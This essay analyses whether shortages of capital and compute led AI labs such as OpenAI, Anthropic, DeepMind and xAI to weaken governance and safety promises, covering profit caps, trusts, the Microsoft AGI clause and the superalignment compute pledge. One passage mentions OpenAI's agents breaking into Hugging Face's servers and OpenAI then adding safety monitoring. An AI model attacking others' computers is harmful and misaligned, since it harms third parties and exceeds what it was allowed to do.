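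This episode counts against the scarcity claim. OpenAI was short of money, but the founders rejected the terms of its main funder, Elon Musk, over who would control the technology. Their motives were mixed, since Musk's terms would also have reduced their own power. They also hoped to raise money elsewhere. Brockman and Sutskever thought donors might give hundreds of millions of dollars with a real effort, while Sam Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

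OpenAI's leaders then looked for ways around their shortage of money, which is one sign of a binding constraint. In January 2018 they considered selling a digital token that would have let buyers pay for computing power in advance. Members of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support the sale because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility. At the end of that month, Brockman wrote that the people he spoke to had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". He still wanted to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because he considered the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool.

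By March, Altman was working on a compromise that would let four or five large companies invest and earn at most 50 times their money. According to Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed, the companies seemed willing to invest on these terms "just for access reasons". An investor who mainly wants early access to a technology loses little by accepting a limit on profit.

### A limit of one hundred times

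OpenAI expected to need "many billions of dollars" for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and said it had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit. In March 2019 it therefore announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

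Other terms protected the non-profit's control. Investors and employees had to sign agreements stating that the company's duty to its charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

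The timing fits the scarcity claim if expected shortages count. Before they changed the promise, OpenAI's leaders had documented the shortage they expected and checked that investors would accept a new promise. In December 2018, Altman wrote that OpenAI's money should last about two more years, even with fast growth. Musk answered that the lab needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In a draft of the 2019 announcement, Altman also told Musk that the company had tested the structure with possible investors, who seemed to like it, and that a multi-billion-dollar investment was under discussion. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

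A return of 100 times is rare even for a successful start-up, so the limit cost investors little in 2019. Let $I$ be an investor's original stake in dollars, $s$ the fraction of the company it would own without a limit, and $V$ the company's value. Ignoring taxes and the wait for payment, the investor receives

$$\min(sV,\ 100I).$$

Suppose an investor put in $10 million and would own 0.2% of OpenAI after later share sales. The limit on returns is $1 billion, 100 times the investment, and the investor reaches it when the company is worth $500 billion. If OpenAI grows to $1.5 trillion, the shares would be worth $3 billion without the limit, so the investor would lose $2 billion to it. In 2019, an investor who gave that outcome a one in a thousand chance would have put the expected loss at $2 million.

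OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October 2025. If the same investor now thinks the company is equally likely to halve in value or to triple, the stake would be worth $0.5 billion or $3 billion without the limit, an average of $1.75 billion. The limit caps the stake at $1 billion, which lowers the average to $0.75 billion. Removing the limit is therefore worth $1 billion to an investor who put in $10 million, 500 times what the limit seemed to cost in 2019. OpenAI reportedly changed the terms in 2023 so that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After one such increase, removing the limit would be worth $0.9 billion in this example.

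### What the attorneys general changed

By then investors had made the removal a condition of funding. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI failed to convert within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These terms are unusually direct evidence for the scarcity claim, because investors wrote both their demand and its deadline into the contracts.

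OpenAI is a Delaware non-profit based in California, so it could restructure only if neither state's attorney general objected. Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A coalition of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. But in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

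OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on profits. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which KPBS (2025) valued at $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in return for a large purchase commitment.

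The attorneys general attached conditions, which California recorded in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

- The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product.
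- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also sit on the corporation's board.

OpenAI also promised to stay in California. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in all and considers the rule on safety decisions the most important. OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have made the non-profit a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety, as the group had pointed out soon after the deal.

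Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did try in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but the staff and Microsoft defeated the attempt. The requirement for two separate directors is also modest, because everyone else on the foundation's board can also sit on the board of the business. The officials preserved the foundation's legal power to intervene, but a board made up largely of the business's own directors may seldom use it.

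The change in profits was larger. Under the old structure, the non-profit would have received everything above the limits on what investors and staff could earn. Suppose those limits had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion. At a value of $500 billion, the non-profit would have had nothing, so its new 26% stake, worth $130 billion, was a clear improvement. At $10 trillion, it would have had $9 trillion under the old rule and $2.6 trillion under the new one. On these numbers, the old rule is better for the non-profit if OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The non-profit therefore gave up the most in the future the limits were designed for, in which AI made OpenAI enormously rich. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which could restore part of what it lost.

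### The words of the mission

OpenAI's statements of its purpose changed more slowly than its finances. Its April 2018 charter gave the mission in the short form OpenAI still uses, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". But the non-profit kept a version of the founding promise in its American tax returns for years afterwards. It still described its aim in the return for 2023 as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024 it used only the short form, which omits "safely" and the reference to financial return.

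The removal of the reference to financial return from OpenAI's mission statement is more revealing than the removal of the word "safely". The wording without "safely" was already more than six years old, and OpenAI had explained in March 2024 that its mission included "building safe and beneficial AGI". The need for money changed OpenAI's structure long before it changed the description of that structure. From 2019, the non-profit owned a company with investors to repay, yet it went on describing itself as free of such pressure for five years. OpenAI removed that claim from the tax return for the year in which it was negotiating to become a conventional company.

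### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had accepted his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure.

The jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that jurors found Musk had missed the three-year time limit and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Gonzalez Rogers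 suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

Musk had known about the for-profit company since at least 6 March 2019, when Altman sent him the draft announcement. His recorded response, five days later, was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. The verdict leaves open whether money given for a non-profit lab comes with enforceable limits on what the lab can become. A court might still find that it does if the next donor sues sooner. The attorneys general achieved more than Musk did, partly because OpenAI needed their agreement to complete the deal.

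### Anthropic's trust and its Gulf investors

Anthropic limited its investors' control rather than capping their returns. It did this through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it said the trustees would be able to choose more directors as the company passed certain dates and funding targets, and a majority of the board within four years.

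Under the funding trigger, Anthropic's investors could choose fewer directors as the company raised more money, which is the reverse of what a simple version of the scarcity claim predicts. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could still change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the required supermajority rose as the trust's powers grew. Investors who accepted these terms gave up most of their control unless they could later act together.

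The need for money changed whom Anthropic would accept as an investor. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out money from Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. In July 2025, *Wired* published an internal message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected the money to enrich dictators, and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." He estimated the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

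Amodei's message is nearly as direct as Sutskever's 2016 email on recruitment. As head of Anthropic, he named the scarce resource and who held it, and accepted a downside he had previously wanted to avoid. He also recognized that investors who might contribute to later rounds could gain soft power over the company even without a board seat, so he sought purely financial investments. The earlier refusal wasn't strictly a testable public commitment, though, because Anthropic had never published a rule about which governments' money it would take. The message is good evidence that a shortage of capital changes what a lab will accept, but weaker evidence that it makes a lab break its public commitments.

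### Shares without much say

Anthropic (2026) filed for a public share sale on 26 October 2026. The filing divides the votes in an unusual way, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out:

- Class A is the stock the public can buy. All of it together never has more than 49.9% of the votes.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it.
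- Class T is the trust's single share. It elects a majority of the board and never expires.
- Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A but almost no votes. Its holders include Amazon and Google.

Class E is the fifth and last share class. Class F gives the founders the deciding vote on nearly everything else, including the directors the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The Class F share ceases to exist once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

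Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has given 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, to a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes.

This protects the company from a buyer like the one in Gadinis's Twitter example, but it doesn't necessarily protect the mission from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the seven founders can overrule the trust if enough employees agree. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The four trustees in office when Anthropic filed were a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve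 chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. OpenAI's founders objected in 2017 to one person controlling advanced AI, whereas Anthropic's investors have accepted control by seven founders, subject to the trust.

A company can be liable for misleading investors in a share prospectus, so Anthropic's description of its commitments in its own prospectus is informative. Anthropic warned there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found the discussion brief and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. According to him, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless AI took over much of the work of improving AI, and that it wouldn't slow development on its own. Experts told Ortutay that the company had left itself wide discretion over how to measure its benefit to society.

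At that point, Anthropic had plenty of money for its immediate needs but needed far more for later. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised, and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it had committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, six times its cash. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put future leases on computing and infrastructure alone at $417 billion.

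Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Associated Press, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) called a record. The 5% of the company given to the public benefit fund was then worth about $75 billion, nearly as much as the sale raised. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the gift among the choices that Amodei considers good for safety and costly to the company.

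### xAI drops its status and OpenAI waits

Musk's own lab, xAI, gave up a public commitment with much less argument. Musk had set it up as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had ended that status by 9 May 2024, when he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable structure. Later in May 2024, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion.

The timing fits the scarcity claim, but no public document shows that any investor asked for the change. Musk controlled the company, and the status imposed few duties that outsiders could enforce, so keeping it would probably have cost investors little. xAI may have dropped it for convenience. xAI later became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Investors in that offering therefore put nearly as much money into a company whose AI lab had no formal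 public purpose as others had paid for shares in a lab that had a trust.

OpenAI has taken longer to list. It filed confidentially with the American securities regulator in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). It hadn't set a date, and said it might be a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. He said he was glad to be able to work on safety and alignment, and with governments and the rest of the industry, as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026).

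If safety was the real reason for the delay, OpenAI put off using a large source of capital to keep a commitment. But in June, before the autumn's public alarm about AI, it had already mentioned the advantages of staying private, and it had shown it could raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors. The delay would be stronger evidence against the scarcity claim if OpenAI had been unable to get the money elsewhere.

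### Profit gave way before control

Promises about profits and promises about control have fared differently.

| Company and date | Limit on investors' profits | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | No investors | The non-profit's board |
| OpenAI, 2019 | 100 times the stake for the first round | The non-profit's board |
| OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | None | Stockholders |
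| OpenAI, October 2025 | None | The non-profit foundation |
| xAI, after May 2024 | None | Stockholders, led by Musk |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | None | The trust for a majority, the founders' share for the rest |

OpenAI's limit on profits lasted six years and ended when investors made their funding conditional on its removal. Restrictions on investors' control have lasted longer. Investors have repeatedly accepted them, most notably in November 2026, when they paid a record sum for shares that carry almost no voting power. The scarcity claim fits this record only if it is narrowed to say that a shortage of capital endangers promises that reduce investors' returns. Investors may accept less control if they expect the people in charge to make them rich anyway. Amoral drift through equity could produce the same result, since employees and suppliers who own shares also want profits more than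 board seats.

Investors' tolerance may reflect a weak bargaining position. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, such technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. This is probably because the companies that investors most want to own can insist on giving them weak votes, not because weak votes improve returns. By the same logic, Anthropic could keep its trust because investors were competing to give it money. If so, capital was easier for Anthropic to obtain than its enormous commitments suggest, and we can learn little from its case about what a lab would concede if investors were reluctant.

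OpenAI in 2019 was closer to that position. It had failed to raise enough money as a non-profit, but it still persuaded investors to accept a cap on their returns and control by a charity. The cap seemed unlikely to cost them much, and some of the companies OpenAI had approached wanted access more than profit. So even a lab that badly needs money can keep a promise that costs investors little at the time. OpenAI's promise became vulnerable once the company's success made it expensive for investors.

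The attorneys general's role is harder to explain by OpenAI's need for money. OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control while it needed tens of billions of dollars, and two attorneys general made it keep that control. The deal could not close without their consent, but calling that consent OpenAI's scarcest resource would be circular, because it identifies the resource from the concession it is supposed to explain. The dated contracts show only that investors wanted a restructuring by certain deadlines. SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025 even though the foundation still appointed the board, so OpenAI had evidently offered to give up more than its investors needed.

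## Compute: promises that depend on suppliers or use up chips

Much of the money that AI labs raise goes to the companies that own chips and data centres. These companies can also ask for privileges, such as exclusive rights to a lab's technology. A shortage of compute can weaken a promise even when no supplier asks for anything, because keeping some safety promises takes up chips that the lab could use for other work.

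### DeepMind's terms with Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Demis Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, which let DeepMind operate separately from Google. Google also reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders could not hold Google to it.

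DeepMind obtained these terms while it could still refuse to sell and Facebook was also interested in buying it. After the sale, Google paid for DeepMind's staff and computers. In 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health unit, a few months after an independent ethics board had told DeepMind to do more to establish its independence from its parent company. MIT Technology Review expected the move to deepen fears about patients' privacy. DeepMind replied that its contracts with hospitals were unchanged and that the hospitals still controlled the data.

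DeepMind's managers also tried to negotiate a more independent structure, suggesting a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profits use, but Google ended the talks in April 2021. Google had a financial reason to refuse, since it had paid for the lab and was still covering its losses. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

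DeepMind's position weakened because, after the sale, it could no longer turn to anyone but Google for money and computers. It had needed both before the sale too, so a change in its scarcest resource can't explain the weakening. In Emerson's terms, Google gained power over DeepMind by becoming the only source of something DeepMind already needed.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI kept its own board but sold rights to its technology to its main supplier. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and its preferred partner for selling some "pre-AGI technologies". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes OpenAI's promise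 that licences for AGI would benefit the non-profit and the rest of humanity. These terms were a public commitment that limited what a supplier of compute could obtain.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows its revisions. Microsoft's exclusivity changed over the same period.

| Date | Effect of AGI on Microsoft's rights | Microsoft's exclusivity |
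|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The rights cover only technology that falls short of AGI | All of OpenAI's cloud computing |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | All of OpenAI's cloud computing |
| January 2025 | No change | OpenAI's service for developers, plus first refusal on new computing capacity |
| October 2025 | Independent experts must confirm that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's service for developers |
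| April 2026 | None | None |

The $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Under the contract's definition of AGI, Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so its technology could have met the charter's definition years before it met the contract's.

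Microsoft (2025) announced the January 2025 terms when OpenAI was starting Stargate, a data-centre project with other partners. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced the expert panel along with Microsoft's support for its restructuring. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly said that OpenAI's new funders had not changed the terms of their partnership and that the definition of AGI still stood (Microsoft, 2026). They dropped the AGI clause two months later. The Decoder, citing The Information, attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to offer products through another cloud company. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from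 reselling them. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, regardless of what OpenAI has built by then.

OpenAI kept AGI out of its deal with Microsoft in 2019, when it had no other cloud supplier, and gave up that limit in 2026, when it had several. The cap on profits followed a similar course. If dependence on a supplier alone explained these concessions, OpenAI should have made its largest one in 2019. Microsoft gave up little by accepting the AGI exclusion then, because AGI seemed remote. By 2026 the clause could have ended a very valuable licence early, so Microsoft had a reason to want it removed, and OpenAI wanted the freedom to sell elsewhere. Both companies got something from the new contract, but the public lost a protection and had no part in the negotiation.

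### What Anthropic's suppliers received

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Anthropic buys from several companies, most of which have also invested in it.

| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to pay | The supplier's financial stake |
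|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | About $20 billion of shares bought in 2026, with up to $10 billion more financing on offer |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | About $5 billion of shares bought in April 2026, $6.2 billion of older loans, and up to $15 billion more on offer |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Shares |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | None reported |
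| Broadcom | Rent for leased equipment | About $1 billion of shares, with up to $42 billion of financing for the rent |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum payments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes most of the other terms, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) covers the shares that Google and Broadcom bought in November.

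These suppliers received little formal control. The shares Google and Amazon bought in the spring carry no votes, and the agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. Their influence is more likely to come from the conditions on their money. Google can defer part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, it might miss a revenue target, and Google could then defer financing. That threat is weak for now, because Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets and it has plenty of cash.

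The minimum payments matter more. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion even if it leaves the machines idle, and it can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Spread evenly over the contracts, that is about $35 billion a year, or three-quarters of Anthropic's annualized revenue in spring 2026. Its customers, by contrast, can often reduce their use with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If Anthropic stopped training for three months, it would still owe the cloud companies nearly $9 billion for those months. It could recover some of this by using the spare chips to serve more customers, but not if it also stopped sales.

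Several suppliers are also rivals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from what it buys. SpaceX, another supplier, owns xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). By October the agreed payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month. From early 2027 either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice.

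Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence in the ways Pfeffer and Salancik described. It spent years on software that moves work between chips from four makers, and it has begun leasing equipment for its own data centres, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The leasing partly replaces one dependence with another. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom is financing some of the rent with notes at 9% interest.

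These suppliers got guaranteed revenue and shares in Anthropic, both of which give them an interest in its growth. That interest might make it harder for Anthropic to keep a safety promise that would slow its growth, even if the suppliers never mention safety. There is no public evidence that any of them asked Anthropic to weaken such a promise.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The announcement also sought to recruit machine-learning experts who had never worked on safety, and a large supply of chips is attractive to such people.

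*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team could have received 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount promised while OpenAI kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year, roughly in line with You's estimate of the growth in its compute spending. If a team received 20 units every year, its share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. At 5 units a year, its share would have fallen from 5% to 0.2%.

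How much such a promise costs depends on what the chips would otherwise do. Let $N$ be the number of chips a lab has, $r$ the share it reserves for safety, $D$ the number of chips that customers would pay to use, and $v$ the revenue from one chip in an hour. The revenue the lab loses each hour is

$$L = v\,\min\bigl(rN,\ \max(0,\ D-(1-r)N)\bigr).$$

Take a lab that has 10,000 chips, earns $4 an hour from each one in use, and reserves 2,000 of them.

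| Chips that customers would pay for | Customers' chips displaced | Revenue lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0 | Nothing |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | $35 million |
| 10,000 or more | 2,000 | $70 million |

The lab pays the same for its chips in every row. When 3,000 of them are idle, the reservation adds only the cost of some electricity. The lab starts to lose revenue once customers want more than 8,000 chips, and the loss is largest when customers would pay to use every chip.

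The lab could instead take the 2,000 chips from research on more capable models. It would lose no revenue immediately, but its next model would arrive later. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and finds that which option causes the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology. If they would gain a great deal, taking the chips from customers causes a smaller loss than delaying the technology.

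In Gan's baseline, giving safety research its extra compute early is also better. Taking that compute from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was smaller. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly research reduces danger. They are still relevant to OpenAI's wording, which allowed the company to postpone most of the compute until the fourth year.

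### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20%. Its share of OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget was much smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team of about 25 and moved its work into other research groups, as Fortune (2024) reported.

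Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike made the complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. OpenAI later told US senators that the promise covered AI safety in general over several years. On that reading, chips used by other safety teams also count, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The promise has turned out to be nearly impossible for outsiders to check, even though it included a percentage and a deadline.

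OpenAI was short of chips throughout. When it made the promise, paying ChatGPT users could send GPT-4 only 25 messages every three hours. In mid-November 2023, Sam Altman paused new paid subscriptions because demand had outgrown capacity. Because OpenAI was turning away paying customers, it belongs in the last row of the table, where reserving chips means giving up the most.

The scarcity claim explains the refusals well but the promise poorly, since a lab already short of compute should avoid pledging it. OpenAI may have made the pledge to attract researchers, expecting to fulfill it later when it had far more chips, but no internal document confirms this.

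Internal politics is a serious alternative explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute worsened after the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, and he was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the trouble began when the team was formed, which would suggest that OpenAI never meant to deliver. The team never had a period of plentiful chips, which was the only thing that could have shown whether insincerity or scarcity was to blame.

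### The share that safety gets now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute was smaller. One week is also a short sample for work that includes large, irregular experiments.

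The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents it as a measurement, not a target. Anthropic expects the figures to change if labs agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. No outside evaluators monitored the compute that OpenAI gave its superalignment team. If they had been able to see OpenAI's allocations in 2023, they could have reported the shortfall within a few months.

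In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). For every 100 chips doing that work, about 20 more do the monitoring, or a sixth of the combined total. The figure resembles the 2023 promise only by coincidence, because monitoring today's systems is different from research on how to control future ones. Monitoring also grows with the work it covers, whereas the 2023 promise shrank as a share of OpenAI's compute.

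OpenAI introduced the monitoring, which uses a large number of chips, the month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. We would expect this timing if labs change their practices when they learn more about the risks. Self-interest may also have contributed, since a company whose agents attack others' computers can expect lawsuits and angry regulators.

### Positions on chip exports

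American export controls caused DeepSeek's chip shortage by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. They also hold back Chinese competitors in general and may leave more chips for American buyers, so a lab short of compute has a commercial reason to support the controls.

Anthropic supports the controls. In a list that Mowshowitz discusses, Dario Amodei includes this among the safety decisions that hurt the company. The controls themselves probably help Anthropic, so the harm is more likely to come from the companies and officials its position offends. One of those companies is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI labs use and has campaigned against the controls. Anthropic risks less than most labs by annoying Nvidia, because it also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips.

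OpenAI had stopped supporting the controls by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who mentions it in passing and doesn't say when or why. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the change, since OpenAI still needed as many as it could get. Nvidia had become an investor in OpenAI as well as a supplier, and the US government had allowed more sales to China, so OpenAI may have wanted to please either one. But Nvidia had also agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic did not change its position. Support for a government policy is also a weaker test than a promise about the lab's own conduct, because a lab can withdraw its support without breaking its word.

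### Money that could not buy chips

Compute might not belong on the list as a separate resource. Labs buy it with money, and Amazon and Google have given Anthropic money that it largely spends on compute from them. If labs could always buy chips at some price, a shortage of compute would only be a shortage of capital, and counting both would give the scarcity claim an extra chance to fit the evidence by luck.

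Labs have sometimes had money and still been unable to get chips. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers in November 2023, ten months after Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion, according to reports. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had run out of graphics chips and would have to release GPT-4.5 in stages. Liang Wenfeng described the same problem at DeepSeek when he complained about the American embargo.

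Anthropic was in a similar position in 2026. IDC (2026) judged in May that Anthropic needed more compute to keep up with demand and had less committed capacity than OpenAI. That month Anthropic began renting compute from SpaceX, despite its rivalry with xAI. Some of the capacity it has ordered will arrive only between 2028 and 2031, and it could not get those chips today at any price.

Shortages of chips and money differ mainly in how long they last. Over a few months, a lab's supply of chips is nearly fixed and its teams have to compete for them, as OpenAI's safety researchers did at each quarterly budget. Over several years, a lab can order more chips if it can pay for them, so the limit becomes money. Even after its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about three times as much on compute as it held in cash, so its long-term problem is money even though it is short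 of chips now.

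## Regulatory goodwill: pledges made to governments

A lab can't buy a government's decision not to regulate it the way it buys chips or hires researchers, but it can pledge to limit itself. Companies in older industries, especially polluting ones, made such pledges long before AI labs did, and researchers have studied when companies make them and whether they keep them.

### Promising in order to avoid a law

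*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats regulation as a contest that the public enters only if the likely gain is worth the effort of organizing and lobbying. A firm can forestall a law by restraining itself first, because the more it has already done, the less a law would add. This resembles the way companies usually keep rivals out of a market by making entry less profitable, except that the firm's self-restraint leaves its political opponents better off.

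A simplified version shows how the offer depends on the threat. Let $s$ be the public's benefit from a law, $K$ the cost of campaigning for it, $p$ the chance that the campaign succeeds, and $v$ the benefit of a voluntary promise, which stays in place if the campaign fails. A campaign is not worth starting if $p(s-v)$ is no more than $K$. The smallest promise that prevents one is therefore

$$v = s - \frac{K}{p},$$

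or nothing at all if this is negative. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public, a campaign costs 30, and every unit of benefit to the public costs the industry one unit.

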